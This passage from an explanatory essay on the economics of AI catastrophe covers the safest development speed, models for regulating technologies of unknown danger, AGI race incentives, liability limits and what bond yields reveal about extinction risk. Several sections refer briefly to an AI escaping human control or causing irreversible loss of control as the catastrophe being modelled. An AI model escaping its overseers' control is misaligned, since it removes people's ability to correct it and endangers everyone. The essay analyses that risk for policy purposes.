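If haste adds no risk of its own, faster development is always safer. If it does, total risk is lowest at about 1.4 times the present speed and is higher at much slower or much faster speeds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest speed is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that speed, faster development makes people both richer and safer.

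Growth can also lower state risk, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, as they do in Jones's model. Risk may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and later fall as a richer society spends more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a "Kuznets curve", a name economists also use for the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Faster growth makes the safer years come sooner, but only if society spends its new wealth on safety.

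A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up would help if the peak of danger were high enough. For pure state risk, people should cross the peak quickly however high it is, because halving the time halves the accumulated hazard. The height does matter if they could stop before reaching the peak. Suppose they could stay where they are at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, or pass through 25 years at 2 per cent a year and then be safe forever. Crossing carries a 39 per cent risk of extinction. The risk from staying is about 10 per cent over a century, reaches 39 per cent after 500 years and keeps rising. Crossing is therefore the better choice for someone who cares equally about all future centuries, but not for someone who cares only about the next one.

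The same distinction matters for AI, because Bostrom's launch dates depend heavily on counting individual deaths. Suppose his formula used the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes, instead of the yearly chance that a person dies, and that a successful launch removed that danger. The formula would then give the launch date with the best chance of long-term human survival. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, and the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months, and people should launch only once the AI risk is below 1 per cent. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight years.

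## Regulating a technology before its dangers are known

Bostrom's launch dates are based on the assumption that people know how dangerous superintelligence is today and how quickly that danger falls. A regulator facing a new technology usually knows neither. Waiting can then help even if it doesn't make the technology safer, because it gives people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous at all.

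### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology would bring 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does 4 units of damage in each period of use. Laboratory tests during the first period will show for certain whether it is dangerous. On average, a period of use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 units, so the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

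If people can stop using the technology, they should start at once. They gain 0.2 units on average in the first period and another 0.8 in the second, when they use it only if tests have shown it to be safe, for a total of 1.0. If they cannot stop, starting at once commits them to both periods and is worth only 0.4, while waiting for the test results is worth 0.8. Waiting is still better with imperfect tests, as long as they have more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a real danger.

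Now suppose there are no tests, and people can discover that a technology is dangerous only by using it. If they can stop after the first period, the discovery is worth 0.6 units, the difference between 1.0 and 0.4. But if the first sign of danger is that everyone dies, the discovery is worth nothing, because nobody is left to act on it. Waiting is also worth nothing, since it brings no information.

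Real technologies may fall between these cases, with some dangerous ones doing limited harm before they do fatal harm. If extinction counts as a loss of 6 units, equal to two periods of dangerous use, starting at once is better than waiting for perfect tests only if at least two-thirds of dangerous technologies would do survivable harm first. If extinction is ten times as bad, the share must be at least 98 per cent.

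### Adopting gradually

A society can also adopt a technology in some industries and wait in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually strikes, after which every sector still using it does damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. Only some sectors can switch back. They assume that each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, however few sectors use it.

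Let $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ be the quality of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ their growth rates. Let π be the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, δ the yearly hazard rate of a disaster if it is, κ the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and $D$ the sector's damage as a multiple of its output. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a planner should adopt the new one in a sector when

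$$Q_N-Q_O>\pi\,\delta\,\kappa\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(D-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which includes the old technology's future output and all later damage in excess of the new technology's output. As years pass without a disaster, π falls and $Q_N$ rises relative to $Q_O$. The planner therefore adopts the new technology in the least harmful sectors first and adds the others over time.

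In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table shows the results of their formula for two growth rates of the new technology.

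| Years without a disaster | Chance the technology is dangerous | Sectors using it, growth of 2.6% | Sectors using it, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up, taking about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology spreads a little sooner in the first two decades because its advantage over the old one builds up quickly. After that it should spread more slowly, because its capacity for damage grows as fast as its output. Permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 at the lower growth rate but $500 at the higher one. A year's delay also loses little compared with the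 value of the technology's future output.

This result holds only if the damage exceeds the new technology's output. If the damage is smaller, adoption should be faster when growth is faster, though still gradual. The result also depends on risk neutrality (γ = 0), and Acemoglu and Lensman leave higher values of γ for later work.

Private firms would adopt too quickly if they bore only part of the damage. In one example, a sector's private damage is the square root of the social damage. Under the formula, firms would then use the technology everywhere after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher, instead of 43 and 59. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct this. A single tax for the whole economy may not, because it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. AI that spreads disinformation, for example, might be profitable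 for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. If regulators cannot set separate taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most harmful sectors until the risk has fallen.

The model fits extinction less well than it fits disinformation or cyberattacks. In the model, gradual adoption limits the damage because each sector does harm only in proportion to its own use, but an AI that escaped human control in one laboratory could kill people everywhere. Using the technology to learn whether it is safe might also be very dangerous. If a disaster can happen only where people use the technology, and it would kill everyone, then 20 years of use without a disaster would lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 20 to 8 per cent, but the chance of extinction during those years would be 13 per cent.

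### When people learn only by using it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that time alone reveals a technology's dangers. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology.

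With the numbers from the opening example and no discounting, people who can reverse their choice should adopt everywhere at once. That can remain true when the danger is likely enough for a period of use to do more harm than good on average. Without any learning, they should refuse it when the chance of danger exceeds 25 per cent. With learning by doing, they should accept a first-period loss in order to find out, as long as the chance is below 40 per cent. (A sign error in the 2024 manuscript's formula would put this limit at 67 per cent.)

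If people cannot reverse adoption, they have to balance what they learn from it against the damage they cannot undo. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, the best policy is to start with two-thirds of the economy. That policy is worth 0.47 units, compared with 0.40 for adopting everywhere and 0.20 for waiting, which is worth less because it brings no information. Irreversibility therefore makes optimists more cautious. The chance to learn also makes some pessimists more willing to adopt. At a 27 per cent chance of danger, people who could learn nothing should refuse the technology altogether, but those who can learn should still start with about 45 per cent of the economy.

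According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the Gans article it published in 2025, real-world learning reverses the precautionary argument. This is fair for the harms he considers, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He gives good reasons to doubt laboratory tests of these harms. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and change behaviour only when millions of people use it. Generative AI in schools may demotivate students at first but later give them personal tuition, so a test could also delay something useful.

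The argument does not apply to extinction, because learning by doing is valuable only if people can respond to what they learn. It could still apply to AI systems that cause small accidents before large ones, to the extent that those accidents help people predict how more capable systems will behave.

Gans also considers preparing for harm, for example by strengthening cybersecurity or by funding several kinds of AI so that a safer one is available if the leading kind proves dangerous. When people learn about the dangers by using the technology and can reverse its adoption, such preparation partly replaces learning, because discovering a danger early is less valuable when the potential loss is smaller.

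Testing a system with a limited group of users provides information from real use while avoiding some of the danger of full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and such a trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes alone would not work well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each developer believes. For a system that might escape control, the trial would have to be secure enough to prevent a bad result from causing a catastrophe.

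### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns both as the technology grows and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It also cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success.

The regulator first works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it controlled the company directly and had only its own information. It then makes that pace the legal maximum and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly and pays nothing as long as it stays below the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of limits, taxes or subsidies does better in the worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows.

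The worst case is a company that knows no more than the regulator. It follows the limit exactly, and society gets the same result as under direct control. A better-informed company may hold back, and the proof shows that society gains on average when it does. Suppose a safe technology brings society 1 unit and a dangerous one costs it 3, and the company bears a quarter of that cost. Society would want to continue only while the chance of danger is below 25 per cent, but the company would continue up to 57 per cent, so whenever the company wants to stop, society should want it to stop too.

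This speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A government that announced a fixed five-year ban might want to lift it after two years of good news, and companies would plan for that. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the same kind of limit is best when people can also use the time to make the technology safer.

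The guarantee covers only the regulator's ignorance about the company. To calculate the limit, the regulator still needs a probability of danger and a valuation of the harm, and it must be able to measure how far the technology has gone. In the model, losses continue from one period to the next, and no event ends the world. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the decisions about where to set the limit and how to enforce it to democratic deliberation. In June 2026 they judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seemed premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That evidence covers only the systems built so far, and it would look much the same if the danger began at a higher level of capability.

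In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should keep their regulatory options open by not overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. This approach is valuable only if the need becomes clear early enough for governments to act.

### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace the development of AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed a week later with proposals for domestic rules. The economist Li Gan turned these into a model. As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes them, the options are:

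- a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent;
- a delay of, say, nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research;
- a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe, for example 1 per cent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

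A government that adopts the cap also wants to limit delay, to keep a rival country from taking the lead. Gan asks whether the government can promise both. In this model, it must commit to a rule at the start, without knowing how much protection a month of safety research will provide, and it does not learn more about the danger later.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard rate comes partly from operating each model and partly from each advance to a stronger one. Safety knowledge $S$ multiplies both parts by $e^{-S}$, so each increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves the hazard.

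Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make catastrophe 94 per cent likely within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's central (“fitted”) estimate of research productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The time available is 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12.

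The two promises may therefore be compatible, but only if safety research is at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value. At half the fitted value, the research would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Even 57 per cent may not be enough, because a company that spends everything on safety makes no progress towards the final model.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then follow the original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the fitted value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over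 five years, and they receive no services until month 30.

A government with better evidence about productivity could choose a cheaper version.

| Policy | Productivity needed, relative to fitted value | Risk at fitted productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
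| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The second policy lets the hazard exceed the ceiling at the fitted productivity, but it still removes most of the risk. The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these figures suggest. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk is low under Gan's policies because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

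The other proposals set how companies use their computing power, which fixes the dates of development but lets the risk vary. If safety research turned out to achieve nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a 21-month delay in using new models for research would raise it by 16.8 points, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models. With a risk ceiling, less productive safety research would lengthen the delay instead. Under one simple way of enforcing the ceiling, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

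Gan's results also qualify Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. If safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start the pause moves to the tenth month. That later start lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 per cent, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

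### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of its output. The main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up, are the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the group's view that strict safety rules would lower the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, an effect nobody has measured.

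Other forecasters put the risk much lower than 75 per cent. When testing their estimates, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, the final hazard would be only about four times the ceiling, and the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17.2 months to about six.

The assumption that early research protects later models matters even more. If half of safety knowledge became useless as AI advanced, starting with a year of safety research would no longer be enough to keep both promises at the fitted productivity. The model also assumes that companies obey the rule, that assessors can measure the monthly hazard and that inspectors can tell safety research from work on capability. Whatever the true numbers are, its algebra still shows what a government would need to know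 before making both promises.

### Risk and cost in separate columns

Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss of services side by side, without converting one into the other. This avoids having to choose a value for γ, which largely determined how much risk Jones's planner would accept. Gan can also compare policies without setting a value of a statistical life or taking a position on future generations, so people who disagree about those questions can use the same table.

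They must also choose a row of the table themselves. At the fitted productivity, the safest policy gives up 9 percentage points more of five-year services than the policy that gives up the least, and it lowers the risk by 6 points. If loss of control killed everyone, that reduction would be worth nearly 11 years of consumption per person at Jones's value of a life. The extra services would be worth less than half a year of consumption, even if AI services were worth as much as everything people now consume. Most ways of converting risk into money would therefore favour the safest policy.

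The separate columns can also make safety look more expensive than it is. The 13 per cent loss does not include the chance that no one survives to receive the services. Assuming a catastrophe would end the services, full speed would deliver on average little more than a quarter of its planned five-year value, while the slower policy would deliver about 80 per cent of that planned value.

At lower risks, the choice of conversion can reverse the decision. By Bostrom's figures, about 2.5 per cent of people would die during a year's delay, and a successful superintelligence might have saved most of them. That loss is small compared with the benefit of removing most of a 75 per cent risk. If the risk at full speed were 2 per cent, the delay could lead to more deaths than it prevented among people now alive, yet Gan's method would give the same required productivity and the same loss of services.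 A government that also counted future generations might still choose to wait.

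## What company incentives and interest rates say about catastrophe

A government that cannot measure the risk from AI, or cannot enforce a limit on it, might hope that markets would help. Companies might be more cautious because their owners do not want to die, and bond prices might reflect investors' fears.

Self-interest may not stop a company from risking catastrophe, because its owners and employees bear only a small share of the loss. Suppose a developer has 8,000 owners and employees. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 per cent risk of human extinction has an expected cost of $800 trillion for the world but only $800 million for the people behind the company. If they expect to earn $100 billion by building AI first, they have reason to take the risk, even if they value their own lives as highly as regulators do. And if a rival would build the same system anyway, holding back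 would not spare them even the $800 million expected loss.

### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

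The model also has a critical market size, above which companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

A simpler race with invented numbers shows how such a cutoff can arise. Each company's loss from doom is four times the value of the prize to it, and its chance of winning equals its share of all companies' spending on speed. The risk of doom is 50 per cent if the winner spent everything on speed, and it falls in proportion to the square root of the share of the winner's spending that went to speed. The table shows the outcome when no company can gain by changing its own spending.

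| Companies | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of doom | Value of winning, compared with no AGI (prize = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 17% | +0.17 |
| 3 | 18% | 21% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 24% | 24% | −0.21 |
| 10 | 28% | 26% | −0.32 |

With three companies, even the winner would prefer a world without AGI. But a company can't get that world by dropping out, because its rivals may still cause doom. Staying in the race is worth −0.58 to each company, while leaving is worth −0.67 even if the other two then slow to the two-company pace. Dziuda likewise explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

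Competitive pressure to sacrifice safety helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that applied to all companies would relieve that pressure. A company could also help by committing to go slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too, but only if they believe the commitment. A public project that put safety first might have a similar effect.

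Limits on computing power are a less certain remedy. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would depart from the usual government policy of breaking up monopolies.

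*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to delay as well as rush, because waiting lets them learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. It finds a race more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. Like Gans's learning by doing, learning from a rival helps only with survivable accidents.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

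Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when two rivals deploy AGI. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $a$ the chance that it is safe and $D$ the loss to each rival if it is not. If the loser receives a share $x$ of the value, the payoffs are

$$\text{first}=a(1-x)V-(1-a)D-I,\qquad \text{second}=axV-(1-a)D.$$

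The expected loss, $(1-a)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels when a rival compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{a(1-2x)}.$$

Suppose two rivals are developing AGI and the winner takes everything. Deployment costs 1 unit, AGI is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and each rival would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. The rivals race once AGI is worth more than 1.1 units. A developer with no rival would wait until it was worth 12.2, and a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until 23.3. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the thresholds for the lone developer and the planner rise to 112 and 223, but the rivals still race at 1.1. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which the rivals deploy AGI at an expected loss.

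Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a developer thinks its own AGI is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 per cent, deploying first cuts its expected loss from catastrophe by 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if AGI earned nothing. The incentive grows with the size of the loss, $D$, so the developers most afraid of catastrophe may rush the most.

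Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster well short of extinction, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. People might raise their estimates of $D$, but the condition for racing does not depend on $D$.

This result assumes that the rival is certain to deploy, so each developer compares only going first with going second. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting might avoid the catastrophe altogether. With a payoff of zero when neither deploys, the threshold in the example becomes 2.2 when $D$ is 100 and 12.2 when it is 1,000. A warning shot could therefore slow both developers considerably, provided each has some doubt that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts the result with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute, which found that mutual restraint could be stable before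 a race begins if the loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

Inspections could reassure rivals that nobody is close to deployment. But Tan expects them to cause a sprint near the end, when a company that is behind learns it is about to lose everything. Sharing the prize would remove the reason to sprint. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of AGI's value for deployment to match the planner's choice. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to share the profits. However, if AGI gave its owner the complete dominance that the model assumes, the loser could not enforce the agreement.

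### Liability without a claimant

Courts can make companies pay for the harm they do, but only up to the value of what the companies own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, about 75 times its latest annual revenue. At $10 million per death, that would cover 30,000 deaths. A disaster that killed ten million people would cost shareholders no more, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Halving a 1 per cent risk of such a disaster would be worth $500 billion to society but at most $1.5 billion to shareholders. Even a valuation several times higher would not close that gap.

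Compulsory insurance can help with moderately large accidents, because an insurer may have more money than the developer and has reason to inspect the systems it covers. But insurers stay solvent by pooling many losses that rarely happen together, such as house fires, and a global AI disaster would be one enormous loss. If it killed everyone, the insurer would never have to pay, so the risk of extinction adds nothing to the premium that a profit-seeking insurer needs to charge. A low premium could therefore mean that AI is safe, or only that the premium leaves out the risk of extinction.

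As one remedy, Tan proposes that a developer place a large sum in escrow, or in a catastrophe bond, before deploying AGI. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed, so enforcing the penalty would not depend on courts still functioning after a catastrophe.

Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice $D$, or 200 in the earlier example, and admits that no company or state could post that much if $D$ is the cost of global ruin. But this formula is for a deposit that the developer loses only if AGI proves unsafe. If the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment, a deposit of $2(1-a)D$, or 20 in the example, is enough. Both figures include only the two rivals' losses, not those of the rest of humanity.

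Even a smaller deposit would make racing less attractive. Tan also argues that developers cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty aimed at lesser disasters would deter the worst ones too. That is plausible if the same precautions prevent both, but less so if a developer can train away the frequent, embarrassing failures and leave the rare, fatal one in place. The proposal also moves the hardest question from the court to the certifier, who must judge whether AGI is safe before anyone has used it. And a developer that expects total dominance might be willing to lose the deposit.

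A court could instead make a company that causes a smaller accident pay damages for the disaster that the accident might have become. Suppose there are 99 survivable accidents for every one that causes $10 trillion of damage. Adding about $100 billion to the damages for each survivable accident would make the company pay for the large one in advance, with money it might have. This works only if the small accidents come first and somebody knows the ratio of small accidents to large ones, and nobody knows that ratio for extinction.

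### How extinction would enter interest rates

Companies' behaviour may be a poor guide to the danger of advanced AI, but bond prices reflect the choices of millions of savers who are not competing to build it. The argument that bond prices would reveal an expected catastrophe starts from the choice between spending money and lending it.

Using the utility function from the first section, a person who lends one unit of consumption today gives up $c^{-\gamma}$ units of utility. After $T$ years at a real interest rate $r$ (the rate after inflation), they receive $e^{rT}$ units. If consumption has grown at a rate $g$, each of these is worth only $(ce^{gT})^{-\gamma}$, because the lender is richer. The lender also discounts the future at ρ and, with an extinction hazard rate of δ, survives to collect with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. Lending is just worthwhile when

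$$c^{-\gamma}=e^{(r-\rho-\delta)T}\left(ce^{gT}\right)^{-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to

$$r=\rho+\delta+\gamma g.$$

People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to persuade anyone to lend. The table shows this with ρ at 1 per cent.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate at γ = 1 | Real rate at γ = 2 |
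|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| A boom | 10% | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| Doom | 2% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Some of each | 6% | 4% | 11% | 17% |

At γ = 1, a real rate of 11 per cent would be equally consistent with the best and the worst forecasts for AI. A planner deciding whether to use AI needs to know growth and extinction risk separately, but the rate gives only their weighted sum.

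A low rate looks more informative, because it seems to count against both. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In an earlier forum post, they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

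They later tested the link between growth and interest rates. In the abstract of their December 2024 version, which Climateer Investing (2025) reproduced, they report that higher long-term growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates across countries. Some earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi write in their summary of the 2026 version that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both.

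The test covers only the half of the theory that links expected growth to interest rates. Growth prospects differ between countries by a few percentage points, which is enough to estimate the relationship but not to show that it would hold at growth rates of 10 or 30 per cent. Every country has the same exposure to human extinction, so there is no comparable evidence that fear of extinction raises rates.

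### What bond yields did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how American government bonds moved around major AI releases. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If investors took each release as a sign of a coming economic boom or catastrophe, long-term yields should have risen.

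Bond yields fell after the AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which track real rates, fell too. Andrews and Farboodi had found the same pattern in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the releases of 2023 and 2024. To check whether the pattern was due to chance, they compared the release dates with random dates in the same year and repeated the analysis with up to three releases left out.

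They also sorted the releases by whether the website Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around releases that brought the forecast date closer. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to AI progress, but in the direction opposite to the one the simple theory predicts.

With γ = 2, the equation above implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Either effect is hard to accept as a lasting change. If the effects were permanent and added up over 30 releases, investors would have cut their growth forecast by about 1.5 points, or cut their estimate of the yearly risk by nearly 3 points, when they probably never thought the risk was that high.

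An "extreme outcome" here includes both extinction and abundance so complete that nobody needs money. Either would make a future payment worthless to investors. Andrews and Farboodi show that when the chance of such an outcome changes, the values of two assets that pay on the same date change in the same proportion, so their relative price stays the same. Comparing these prices can therefore separate extreme outcomes from ordinary ones, but it can't separate extinction from abundance.

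Later studies found a less consistent pattern. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026) estimated the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. The estimates rose by about one percentage point from the lows of 2020 and 2021 to 2025, but the changes in three-day windows around 26 AI release dates added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

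Good news about AI could lower interest rates in several ways. It could make investors less sure of their future incomes and so lead them to save more as a precaution, although Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this. It could also enrich people who own shares and leave buyers of safe bonds expecting less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes an abstract describing a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and James Paron dispute that falling yields mean investors expect slower growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

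In other models, rates instead rise, and by more than the simple equation implies. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of it. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year rates to 10 to 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down costs and permit lower rates.

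### Why investors might not price extinction

Investors who correctly foresee a boom can bet against long-term bonds and profit when yields rise, but those who correctly foresee extinction can profit only if other investors become frightened early enough to leave time to spend the money. Without that profit, informed traders have little reason to correct prices that don't reflect the risk.

People who fear extinction could still borrow and spend, but a 10 per cent chance of extinction before a $100,000 loan falls due reduces the expected repayment by only a tenth. Nine times out of ten, the borrower will owe the full sum with interest, having already spent the money. Many people would rather plan for the futures in which they survive, and lenders rarely give large, long loans to people who intend to have nothing left.

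Few investors may believe that extinction is likely. Suppose that people who own 1 per cent of all capital see a 50 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, while everyone else thinks the chance is zero. If investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, the yield on a 30-year bond rises by less than 0.02 percentage points. The low yield would accurately reflect what most investors think, but it would not be evidence that they had considered the risk.

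Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors pushes real interest rates down, because savings would be so valuable afterwards. With γ = 2, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event that halves consumption lowers the real rate by about 3 percentage points, provided that bonds still pay. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction raises the real rate by only 1 percentage point, so investors who feared both equally would accept a lower rate than investors who feared neither.

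Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection to the simple argument, which is that growth comes in different forms. If AI brought new goods of the kind Trammell describes, people might save more to buy them.

Investment by large technology firms, by contrast, suggests that they expect fast growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Firms spending on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits rise to match. But their spending provides little evidence about the risk of extinction, since companies in a race may invest heavily even when they fear the result.

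### How much risk a bond yield could hide

Real interest rates can at least rule out some beliefs about extinction risk. If investors put the chance of extinction within $T$ years at $p$, and nothing else changes, the yield on a bond that matures in $T$ years rises by $-\ln(1-p)/T$.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
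| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

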